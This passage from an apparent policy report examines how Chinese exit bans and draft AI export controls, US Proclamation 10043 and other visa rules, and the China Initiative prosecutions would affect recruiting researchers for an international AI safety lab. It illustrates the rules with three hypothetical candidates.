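| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or other body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
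| Breach of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed term |

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers. It requires an actual breach but only a possible danger. For the border offences in the table, the police must already have detained the person. Article 4 does not require detention or a conviction for technology breaches. The commerce ministry, which helps write the technology trade rules, can therefore decide both that someone has broken them and that the person must stay in China.

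Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The authority may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a ban that concerns AI secrets could easily fit that exception. Many people learn of exit bans only when they try to travel, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report. It cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, which counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 and a tenfold rise over five years. These figures show that exit bans have become common in China, but they are little help in estimating how many scientists face them, because ministries impose the technology bans without going to court.

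Article 3 would affect the lab directly because anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller is responsible for its truth and must help officials check it. Officials can ask the traveller for documents and electronic data, and can refuse exit to a person who makes false statements. The lab could not safely describe a two-year research post as a conference visit, even if the candidate asked it to. But Beijing would learn from an accurate letter that the candidate is going to test unreleased foreign models.

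The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, tried to calm public worries about the rules in an online post, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The agency said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and do not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. This is a fair reading of the text for tourists, but it is less reassuring for an AI engineer, who may not know which conversations count as illegal exports.

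In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore tells AFP that the rules give China a "wide remit" because officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust the definitions. Chong adds that outsiders will learn how China uses the powers only when cases appear. Song and Guan describe the regulation more favourably, as balancing openness with security. But they advise companies to carry out legal reviews before staff take long posts overseas or join foreign research projects, and they list AI researchers among those who need particular care. A cautious employer could follow that advice by refusing to let staff go.

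Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens, so it would not apply to Americans at a lab in Shanghai. But CISTEC notes that the 2013 law already lets China stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or regulation forbids their exit. CISTEC thinks China might use this power against foreigners who break export-control rules. Chong mentions Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in Yunnan in June 2026, as a reminder that many kinds of people may be at risk. The US government says the detention was improper, while China says Min Zin was suspected of breaking its laws.

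### Whether safety research is a technology export

A breach of China's technology trade rules can lead to an exit ban. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the technologies China controls as either prohibited or restricted. Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances. Restricted technologies go through a review governed by other laws.

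On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The restricted technologies include AI chip design and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities.

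EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that a model can fall into the restricted group because of its training compute (10²⁶ operations), its size (2 trillion parameters), or a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft does not identify. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. The controls would therefore apply to the companies whose engineers the lab would most like to hire.

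A commerce ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, according to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Letting foreigners use a model through an API does not count as exporting large-model technology, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad does. The draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

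No published summary of the draft mentions safety research as a category. Applying the ministry's principle to the lab's likely projects gives roughly these answers:

| Activity at the lab | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Discussing published papers or models already released as open source | Outside the controls |
| Testing a large Chinese model through an API | Outside the controls on large models |
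| Running new experiments on a foreign model | Probably not an export, since nothing leaves China |
| Copying a restricted Chinese model to the lab's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Explaining unpublished training methods for such a model | Probably an export that needs a licence |
| Bringing AI tools from China that find software flaws | An export that needs a licence |
| Bringing AI tools from China that write malicious code | Prohibited |

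Most ordinary safety research would fall outside the controls. The difficult cases are cyber tests, which need techniques that the draft would restrict or prohibit, and conversations about how Chinese companies train their models. Speech may be enough to count as a transfer. Song and Guan tell companies to check whether "oral communications", portable devices or remote access could move controlled technology across a border. Engineers who leave China take this kind of knowledge with them, and may find it hard to tell which parts came from an employer's restricted project.

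The draft makes some allowance for international work. Joint research that uses resources outside China would qualify for automatic licences, as would participation in setting international standards. Xie and Huang quote the ministry as expecting that exporters could proceed almost as soon as they file. Research with a lab that has its own computers abroad seems to fit the joint research category well. The ministry also promises extra help with exports between members of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization when these are for training, sharing technology or making common rules.

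A Chinese company or university could use these licences if it were the lab's partner. They are less obviously useful to someone who resigns to work at the lab, because the former employer probably owns the technology and has little reason to apply. That person would then risk exporting it illegally, with no easy way to make the export legal.

A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers transfers of ownership to foreigners, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner. Taking a research job is not one of these three cases, but the ministry can add others by notice. EconoTimes relays a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese AI companies were asking officials whether the new rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. A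 Chinese engineer at the lab would face the same uncertainty about what the rules cover.

### Recruits already abroad and recruits whom Beijing sends

Under China's controls, the lab can recruit Chinese staff mainly from people who already live abroad and people whom the authorities allow to leave. Some researchers in China, especially students and staff at small companies, may still be free to travel without permission. But officials plan to lengthen the list of restricted people, and they may add researchers as soon as their work becomes important.

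When the lab hires Chinese scientists who are already abroad, it can choose them itself, without a Chinese office having to judge whether they are reliable. The government also cannot end their jobs by withdrawing a travel permit, at least while they stay out of China. They are still not fully independent, given the National Intelligence Law and the pressure that officials can put on relatives in China.

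A Chinese researcher at the lab who went home to see a parent could be placed under an exit ban. If officials decided that work at the lab had been unlawful and had endangered national interests, they could keep the researcher in China for up to three years. If they treated it as a breach of technology trade rules, the ban would have no fixed end. Some recruits would stop going home, and others would decline the job rather than give up those visits.

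The controls may also increase the number of Chinese researchers abroad. InternetUA reports Bloomberg's view that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. If students respond by leaving before anyone considers them strategic, the lab will find more junior Chinese recruits abroad and fewer with experience at a leading Chinese company.

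People whom Beijing sends could have that experience, and Chinese officials would be more inclined to believe them. There is some reason to think Beijing would send them. According to PBS News, the two governments were making progress on a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents when China published its draft export controls. Beijing seems open to contact on AI safety as long as it keeps close control of who takes part and what they take with them.

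That control creates a problem even if the delegate receives no instructions. Officials are likely to approve people they consider politically safe, and the delegate knows that the next trip may depend on what happens during this one. If the lab found that a leading Chinese model deceives its testers, a delegate who had done the tests honestly might still ask colleagues to soften the report, or decline to sign it. The lab would struggle to tell whether the objection was scientific. Beijing could also recall all its delegates at once if it disliked the lab's plans.

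An international post gives its holder little protection from their home government. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei, then president of Interpol and a Chinese vice-minister, while he was visiting China. He resigned from Interpol in custody, and a Chinese court later gave him a long sentence for bribery. Interpol had no say in losing its president, whatever the merits of the case against him.

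How much this matters depends on the task. The Soviet and American scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment represented their governments, and this worked because both sides could examine the same measurements. Delegates could be just as useful for building verification devices or agreeing on test software, where others can check the results. They are less suitable for deciding which dangers the lab should study or how seriously to take an ambiguous result, which depend on personal judgement.

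The lab could limit the problem by choosing candidates itself and asking Beijing only to let them travel. If officials refused someone, the lab would leave the post empty or choose another candidate rather than accept a ministry's substitute. It could also pay staff directly and publish the number of refusals by each country. China might respond by refusing everyone, so the lab would have to decide how much independence it would give up for Chinese participation. A reasonable compromise would be to accept government nominees for verification work and reserve posts with power over the research agenda for people the lab has selected. The same rule should apply to nominees from Washington, who could also face pressure from their government.

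### How the rules affect A, B and C

A, the engineer at a leading Chinese AI company, would have the hardest time leaving. If Bloomberg's sources are right, A probably needs government approval for any foreign trip, and the company may be holding A's passport. A two-year post is a much bigger request than a conference. The draft export controls could cover A's knowledge of a frontier model, and the team A wants to join may run cyber tests that use restricted techniques. Resigning would end the employer's control of A's passport but might not take A off a government list. It might also draw attention, because lawyers already treat departures to overseas competitors as a warning sign. The most realistic route is an arrangement between the lab and Beijing in which the company applies for any licences. The lab should then regard A as a delegate, even if A seemed independent at the interview.

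B, the professor at a civilian university in Beijing, has a better chance of being allowed to leave. B works on open research and has no company secrets to export, and published work falls outside the draft catalogue. The main obstacle is the university, which may hold B's passport and has to grant two years of leave. It may be more willing if B keeps the professorship and promises to return. The 2026 curbs on company staff are not reported to cover B, but older limits on key university researchers might, particularly if B advises the government or also works on sensitive projects. An official who approved B's leave could later shorten it, so B might feel unable to criticise a Chinese model in public, even if B is honest and well qualified.

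C, the postdoc with a first degree from Harbin Institute of Technology, needs no exit permission because C already lives outside China. The degree causes C trouble with foreign screeners, but it is irrelevant here because Article 4 does not mention universities. C probably learned most of what they know about current AI abroad, so bringing that knowledge to the lab would not take it out of China. The difficulty begins with C's first trip home, because C might not be allowed to leave again. The lab cannot rule this out, but it can tell C what the regulation allows, offer to pay for relatives to visit instead, and keep C off projects that a Chinese ministry might call a security threat.

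## Proclamation 10043 and other US entry rules

A researcher who is free to leave China still needs a visa. If the lab is in the United States, the researcher may be unable to get one because of Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed on 29 May 2020 and Joe Biden kept. People it bars may still be able to enter as employees, although the second Trump administration has tried to make that route far more expensive.

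### Whom the proclamation bars

The proclamation relies mainly on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival would harm American interests. Section 1 of the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) bars people who meet four conditions:

1. They are nationals of the People's Republic of China.
2. They want to enter on an F or J visa to study or do research.
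3. They are not coming for undergraduate study.
4. They have a link to an entity in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion.

Links through work, study or research never expire, so a degree finished in 2005 has the same effect as one finished last year. Section 1 covers funding only if the person "receives" it now. But the University of Massachusetts (2020) tells its staff that past funding counts too, and a cautious applicant would assume the same.

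The preamble cites the risk from students and researchers associated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, as the reason for the order. Section 1 is much broader because it doesn't require a tie to the army or military research. Someone who studied accounting at a suspect university and now wants to do AI research would meet the fourth condition.

For a lab, the most important limit is that section 1 applies only to F and J visas. It does not cover a Chinese engineer who comes on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, even if the engineer has three degrees from Harbin Institute of Technology. It also does not cover a scientist who comes on a business visa for a week of meetings, so a lab in another country could still send such people to visit American developers.

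Section 6 of the order directs the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who fit the description, though the order doesn't expel anyone. According to Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration law firm, people whose visas are revoked don't immediately lose the right to stay, but they need a new visa to return after a trip abroad. A visa doesn't guarantee entry. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), a page the university has kept up to date, reported in August 2024 that border officers had taken some students aside for questioning.

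### The exemptions a lab could use

Section 2 exempts permanent residents, spouses of American citizens and several other groups. Three of its exemptions could help a lab recruit people who would otherwise be barred.

Section 2(a)(iv) exempts travel to the United Nations under the UN headquarters agreement, and anyone whom the United States must admit "pursuant to United States obligations under applicable international agreements". If a treaty founded the lab and obliged the United States to admit its staff, a researcher with a Harbin degree could enter on a J visa despite section 1. The wording does not mention Senate approval, so a binding agreement signed by the president alone might be enough. The exemption would not cover the staff of a lab set up as an American charity or under a non-binding memorandum, because the United States would have no obligation to admit them.

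No lab is known to have tried this. In 2014 Washington denied a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for UN ambassador, even though the UN headquarters agreement seemed to protect him. The lab's founders would need to write the duty to admit staff in specific terms, with a deadline for each decision. They could also ask Washington to formally recognise the lab as an international organisation. Employees of such organisations normally enter on G visas, which section 1 does not cover, so they would not need the exemption.

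Section 2(a)(v) exempts people working in a field that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. This may not help safety researchers, because a State Department fact sheet lists AI among the covered fields, along with semiconductors, quantum computing and others, according to Chodorow Law Offices. The State and Homeland Security departments have decided which fields qualify but have not published their decision. The exemption depends on the field rather than the project, so a lab could argue that agreeing on definitions of an AI incident has no military use, but an officer may go only by the word "AI" on the form.

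The national-interest exemption in section 2(a)(vii) is more flexible because officials can apply it to any person. If the United States helped pay for the lab, it could promise at the start to treat approved recruits as serving the national interest. That would be easier to negotiate than a treaty, but a new administration could stop granting the exemptions.

### The unpublished list

Under section 3(a), the Secretary of State identifies the people covered "in his or her sole discretion". The State Department has never published a list of the entities it counts as supporting military-civil fusion. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought it was unlikely to publish one, because China could then work around the list. In June 2021 the Association of American Universities, the American Council on Education and 39 other associations asked the department to explain the proclamation's scope, according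 to the encyclopedia article *Proclamation 10043*.

Universities and lawyers have therefore had to infer the criteria. The University of Massachusetts expects the most trouble for people from universities under China's industry ministry (the Seven Sons) and for those funded by the China Scholarship Council, a large source of state scholarships for study abroad. Chodorow Law Offices reports that some scholars funded by the council say they were refused visas.

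The best public clue to which company employees may be refused visas is the US Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". On 10 June 2026 the department named 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. It classed both as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with China's industry ministry. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that applicants with ties to a listed company may now be denied an F or J visa.

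This is plausible, but it does not follow automatically. The proclamation's definition of fusion requires diverting foreign technology to the armed forces, and a company can be affiliated with a ministry without doing that. The Pentagon's list also doesn't bind the Secretary of State, and Alibaba is suing to get off it. Still, an officer who wanted a reason to refuse an Alibaba engineer could now cite the list. Section 1 also sets no minimum length for past employment, so a summer internship at Baidu might be enough.

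### How many people it has stopped

The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under Proclamation 10043 by September 2020. To estimate how many students the order would block each year, Zwetsloot and colleagues had to guess which universities it covered. They chose the 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List: the Seven Sons, Sichuan University, Tianjin University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China.

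They calculated from the universities' reports that 2,847 of the 2019 graduates had gone straight on to further study in the United States. Where a university gave only a total for study abroad, they assumed that 32 per cent of those students had chosen the United States, the average at the other universities. The count left out anyone who worked for a year before applying, so they suggested a range of 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, which matched what unnamed officials had told the New York Times and Reuters.

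That would be 16 to 27 per cent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year. The share appears to be smaller among doctoral students. In a survey of people finishing American doctorates in 2017, 546 of the 5,624 Chinese citizens with a first degree from China, or about 10 per cent, had earned that degree at one of the 11 universities.

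Zwetsloot and colleagues had low confidence in their estimate. It would be much too low if officials also counted universities such as Tsinghua. It also leaves out researchers on J visas, the group a lab would be most likely to invite, because the team lacked data on them.

The government's published count of refusals is lower. It comes from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, an annual table that sorts refusals by legal ground. The US fiscal year ends in September, so the 2020 figure covers only the order's first four months. "Overcome" means that an applicant later got past a refusal, for example by showing that the ground did not apply.

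| Fiscal year | Refusals under Proclamation 10043 | Refusals in the general row for 212(f) proclamations | Overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | Counted separately | 3 |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Counted separately | 47 |
| 2022 | Not published | 1,764 | 123 |
| 2023 | Not published | 1,209 | 75 |
| 2024 | Not published | 1,102 | 48 |

The 1,964 refusals in 2021 are between two-fifths and two-thirds of the estimate, even though they include researchers as well as students. The pandemic was still disrupting travel that year, and some people with a degree from a suspect university surely did not apply. Applicants overcame only 47 refusals in 2021, about one for every 42 that officers issued.

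Since fiscal 2022 the State Department has not listed refusals under Proclamation 10043 separately. It probably includes them in the general row for presidential proclamations, together with refusals under other orders. If so, the figures for 2023 and 2024 are upper limits on refusals under Proclamation 10043, and those refusals fell by at least 44 per cent between 2021 and 2024.

The fall could have happened without officers becoming more lenient. Applicants with the wrong degree may have learned to go elsewhere, and an officer can use another ground to refuse those who still apply. Failure to show that they qualify for a temporary visa, for example, accounted for about three million refusals in 2024. The published tables do not give the nationality, field or university of anyone refused, so they cannot show how many AI researchers the order has stopped.

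### The case for the order and the case in court

In a 2020 fact sheet, the White House presented the order as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology, and promised that it would not affect students with legitimate reasons for coming. Chodorow Law Offices objects that section 1 bars people because of where they studied, regardless of why they want to come. The firm is right about the text, since none of the four conditions concerns what an applicant intends to do.

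The government could answer that intentions are easy to hide. Chodorow Law Offices itself has seen scientists conceal links to the Chinese military. But ordinary security checks caught them, which suggests officials can find at least some dangerous applicants without barring everyone from a given university. Nobody outside the government knows how many the checks miss. Zwetsloot and colleagues took no position on whether the order works, because that would require comparing it with alternative policies.

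Eighteen students brought a class action against the proclamation on 27 June 2022, but the suit failed. The law favours the government in such cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court read section 212(f) as giving presidents very wide discretion when it upheld a ban on travellers from several countries. Under its section 7, Proclamation 10043 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A lab should not plan on a court striking down the proclamation.

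Section 4 of Proclamation 10043 keeps it in effect until a president ends it, and neither Biden nor Trump has done so. Chodorow Law Offices was still advising applicants about it in June 2026.

### Student and exchange visas since 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He did not define either term. In *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, Guerra (2025) estimated that "critical fields" would cover between several hundred and 2,000 graduate students if it meant subjects with likely military uses, such as missile design. If it meant all 18 technologies on a White House list that includes AI, it would cover more than 100,000. Adding students with party connections brought the total to more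 than 150,000 of the 283,025 students from China and Hong Kong.

The party test could affect people who have never joined the party. Guerra estimates that 40,000 to 55,000 of these students have a parent who is a member, assuming that members' children are two or three times as likely as others to study abroad. That assumption is a guess, but the party has 99 million members, so any test based on relatives would affect many students.

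Trump soon took a friendlier position, saying in August 2025 that the United States would let in 600,000 Chinese students. There is no known public count of visas revoked because of Rubio's announcement. The announcement's lasting effect may be on people deciding where to apply, because they can't rely on either Rubio's statement or Trump's.

The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports a Center for Immigration Studies finding that the State Department issued 46 per cent fewer F-1 student visas to Chinese applicants in May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017. The center, a think tank that favours lower immigration, chose 2017 to avoid the distortions of the pandemic, but the comparison therefore includes declines from before Trump returned to office. The department also stopped booking new student interviews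 for about three weeks in the summer of 2025. The 46 per cent figure includes undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 exempts, but leaves out J visas.

Indian students, who face no such order, had an even larger fall of 60 per cent, so rules aimed at China can't be the main cause of the decline. *Policy Actions Aimed at International Students and Scholars* (Association of American Universities, 2026) gives federal figures for all nationalities in 2025-26, with new international enrolment down 17 per cent and graduate students down 12 per cent. A lab in the United States would recruit from a smaller pool of foreign graduates for years.

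In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to limit how long foreigners on F and J visas can stay. They have long been able to stay for as long as their programme lasts, which the department called a loophole (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026). The new rule would give most of them up to four years, after which they would have to apply for an extension (The News International, *Trump tightens visa rules for students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists*, 2026).

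A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September, a day before it was due to take effect (The Irish Times, *Judge blocks Trump limits*, 2026). *Judge Blocks Immigration Rule Limiting Students to Four Years* (Anderson, 2026) describes the order as preliminary relief for universities nationwide. *Trump’s four-year visa cap blocked in courts* (Times Higher Education, 2026) warns that higher courts could overturn it. *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* (University at Buffalo) tells F and J visa holders that their status is unchanged for now.

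Even if the government wins, a two-year post at the lab would fit easily within the limit. A researcher who wanted to stay past the limit would need Homeland Security to approve an extension in the middle of a project, and the department could reconsider someone the consulate had cleared four years earlier.

### Work visas and the $100,000 fee

The lab can avoid Proclamation 10043 by hiring a Chinese scientist on an H-1B visa. However, since September 2025, another proclamation based on section 212(f) has barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employer pays $100,000 (White House, 2025). Employers previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. Hiring twenty scientists this way would cost the lab $2 million in fees.

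The courts have so far sided with employers. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He considered it a tax that Congress had never authorised, and an appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a judge in California also struck down the agencies' policies for collecting the fee, because the agencies had not followed the required procedures.

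Trump extended the restriction anyway in a new proclamation on 18 September 2026 (White House, 2026). Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that the extension lasts one year and that the government's appeal continues. The lab would therefore have to budget for the fee, though it may never owe it.

Some recruits would be exempt from the fee even if the government won. The original order generally did not apply to foreigners already in the United States on student visas, or to ordinary renewals. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that officials can also exempt a person, a company or an industry. A separate proposal would make the fee permanent at $103,265, but only for H-1B visas that count towards the annual cap. Non-profit and government research organisations are exempt from that cap, so a public lab might pay no fee under the proposal.

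An H-1B applicant still faces security checks. Whatever the visa, the law bars anyone who a consular officer has reason to believe is coming to break American export rules, which could include sharing controlled technology with a colleague. Officers send doubtful cases to other agencies for a check known as Visas Mantis. Chodorow Law Offices reports that these checks have sometimes taken more than a year, and one client waited eight years. Formal refusals are rarer than delays. In fiscal 2024 officers refused 136 temporary visas worldwide on the legal ground covering espionage, sabotage and illegal technology transfer, down from 586 in 2020.

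A president could also close this route quickly. Trump signed the H-1B order on 19 September 2025 and it took effect two days later. A similar order could extend the military-civil fusion test to work visas, perhaps while a recruit is waiting for an interview.

### J visas and work visas for A, B and C

A, the engineer at a leading Chinese AI company, would probably be refused a J visa if the company is Alibaba or Baidu. For companies not on the Pentagon's list, Chodorow Law Offices suggests asking whether they meet any of its criteria, which include research projects with the industry ministry and premises in a military-civil fusion zone. Many large Chinese technology companies would struggle to rule out all of these criteria. A can legally apply for an H-1B, but the security check could be slow. An officer might worry about an expert on frontier models who plans to test unreleased American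 ones and then return to a Chinese competitor. The lab could help by describing exactly which systems A would use and keeping A's start date flexible.

B, the professor at a civilian university in Beijing, is the kind of visitor the J visa is meant for. The result depends on whether the State Department's unpublished list includes B's university. B would have a good chance if the list is close to the 11 universities that Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed, and almost none if it extends to every university with credentials for secret weapons research. B should apply early, since a long security check could use up much of B's leave. Exchange visitors whose programme either government pays for must generally spend two years at home before they can take an H-1B or settle in the United States, which might reassure a university that fears losing B for good. An H-1B would avoid the proclamation but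 would not require B to return home.

C, the postdoc with a first degree from Harbin Institute of Technology, should expect to be refused a J visa. C appears to meet all four conditions, and the degree still counts despite years of work at a foreign university. Section 1 would no longer apply to C if C became a citizen of another country or a permanent resident of the United States, but either would probably take longer than the lab could wait.

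An H-1B is much more promising, and C's long absence from China may help in the security check. If C's record is strong enough, the lab could also try an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Neither Proclamation 10043 nor the $100,000 fee applies to the O-1. The lab should start with one of these work visas rather than a J visa, because if the J visa were refused, C would have to declare the refusal on every later US visa application.

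## The China Initiative and the risks to American participants

Americans who work with Chinese colleagues at an international lab may be investigated at home over what they disclosed and who paid them, and they may lose federal grants. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, is the clearest example of the harm such investigations can do. Since it ended, agencies and members of Congress have written or proposed funding rules that would affect far more researchers than the prosecutions did.

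### From spying to undisclosed ties

Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to prosecute people who stole trade secrets or spied for China. The Justice Department said the scale of the problem justified singling out one country. By its count, about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. The department also told prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might use to obtain technology.

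Prosecutors usually accused academics of hiding a Chinese job, grant or bank account, and charged this as a false statement, a tax offence or wire fraud (here, obtaining grant money by deception). They seldom charged academics with passing on secrets.

The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the best count comes from a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. It contains 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying for a foreign government and ordinary trade secret theft. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly failures to disclose foreign ties, and these made up 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by December 2021,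 but many cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of US courts.

According to The Wire China, the same investigation found that some 20 US-based academics had been indicted. Prosecutors had formally accused only one of them of stealing secrets, and four had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

### Chen, Hu and Tao

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalised American, was one of the best-known defendants. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors alleged that he had hidden Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy when applying for a grant in 2017. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after department officials said that the application had not required him to disclose those affiliations. MIT paid for Chen's defence.

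Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian who worked on nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, had NASA funding and a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. Prosecutors said he hid the post to get around a law restricting NASA's cooperation with China. The university fired him while he was under house arrest. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information against Hu, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. In September the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The university later gave him his job back.

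Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, became the first academic charged under the China Initiative in August 2019. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at Fuzhou University in China. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of wire fraud and a false statement, but the trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because Tao had not deceived anyone out of money. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the false-statement conviction, ruling that his statement to the university could not have influenced any federal funding decision.

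In December 2021, however, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his role in a Chinese talent programme and failing to report income and a bank account in China. Lieber had denied the role to investigators, whereas the cases against Chen, Hu and Tao depended on what ambiguous forms required them to disclose.

### Why the department ended the programme

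Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work and that he had found no sign of racial bias in their decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

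Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. His division would supervise academic cases more closely and consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the deception mattered to the funder and whether the case affected national or economic security. It could leave weaker cases to civil or administrative penalties.

The share of defendants with Chinese heritage does not by itself refute what Olsen said about bias. China's talent programmes recruited heavily among ethnic Chinese scientists abroad, so even fair investigators looking for undisclosed members would have found many with Chinese heritage. The failed cases are better evidence against the department. Prosecutors charged Chen before establishing that the form required the disclosure, though the funding agency could have settled this before the arrest.

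Scientists also faced risks outside the criminal courts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign support. In March 2023 Jeffrey Mervis reported in Science that 103 of the 246 scientists in these inquiries had lost their jobs, about five times the number of academics indicted. Most of these scientists never had a trial at which they could contest the evidence.

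### Evidence that the programme deterred scientists

Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Their study, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them.

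These figures probably overstate the average scientist's fear, since people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022 and had no earlier round for comparison. Some respondents will also have been thinking of anti-Asian violence during the pandemic.

The same team used the addresses on scientific papers to trace researchers of Chinese descent who left American institutions. About 900 left in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021, figures also reported in NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. Departures had been rising long before 2018 but rose faster afterwards. Better salaries and laboratories in China and pandemic travel rules could each explain part of the faster rise.

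Most leading AI researchers stayed in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang's sample showed. Many more people seem to have considered leaving than left. But an international lab also loses out when a scientist stays in America and avoids Chinese colleagues, and counts of departures don't include those cases.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, is less affected by the pandemic because its data on students stop in 2019. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after US-China tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in America fell by an estimated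 2 to 6 per cent. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the tensions, including visa delays and the trade war, so it cannot show how much the prosecutions contributed.

Chinese scientists' work suffered too. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), compared researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the programme with researchers who had not. The average quality of the first group's papers fell after 2018, and it fell further for the most productive researchers. An official who wanted to slow Chinese science could call this a success, though it requires ending open collaborations, most of which involved no secrets.

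More recent counts show that collaboration has not recovered. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, a data project on biomedical papers, found that China's share of international collaborations with NIH funding fell from 20 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2023. The share fell less among papers without NIH money, which suggests that pressure from the funder made some difference. Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University offers another explanation in the same project, that more people have been going back to China.

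*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (Hu Dingkun, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a November 2025 report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. The report found that joint US-Chinese papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while China's overall rise in science did not slow. That period covers the prosecutions, the pandemic and Proclamation 10043, so the fall is the combined result of all three.

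### Attempts to revive it

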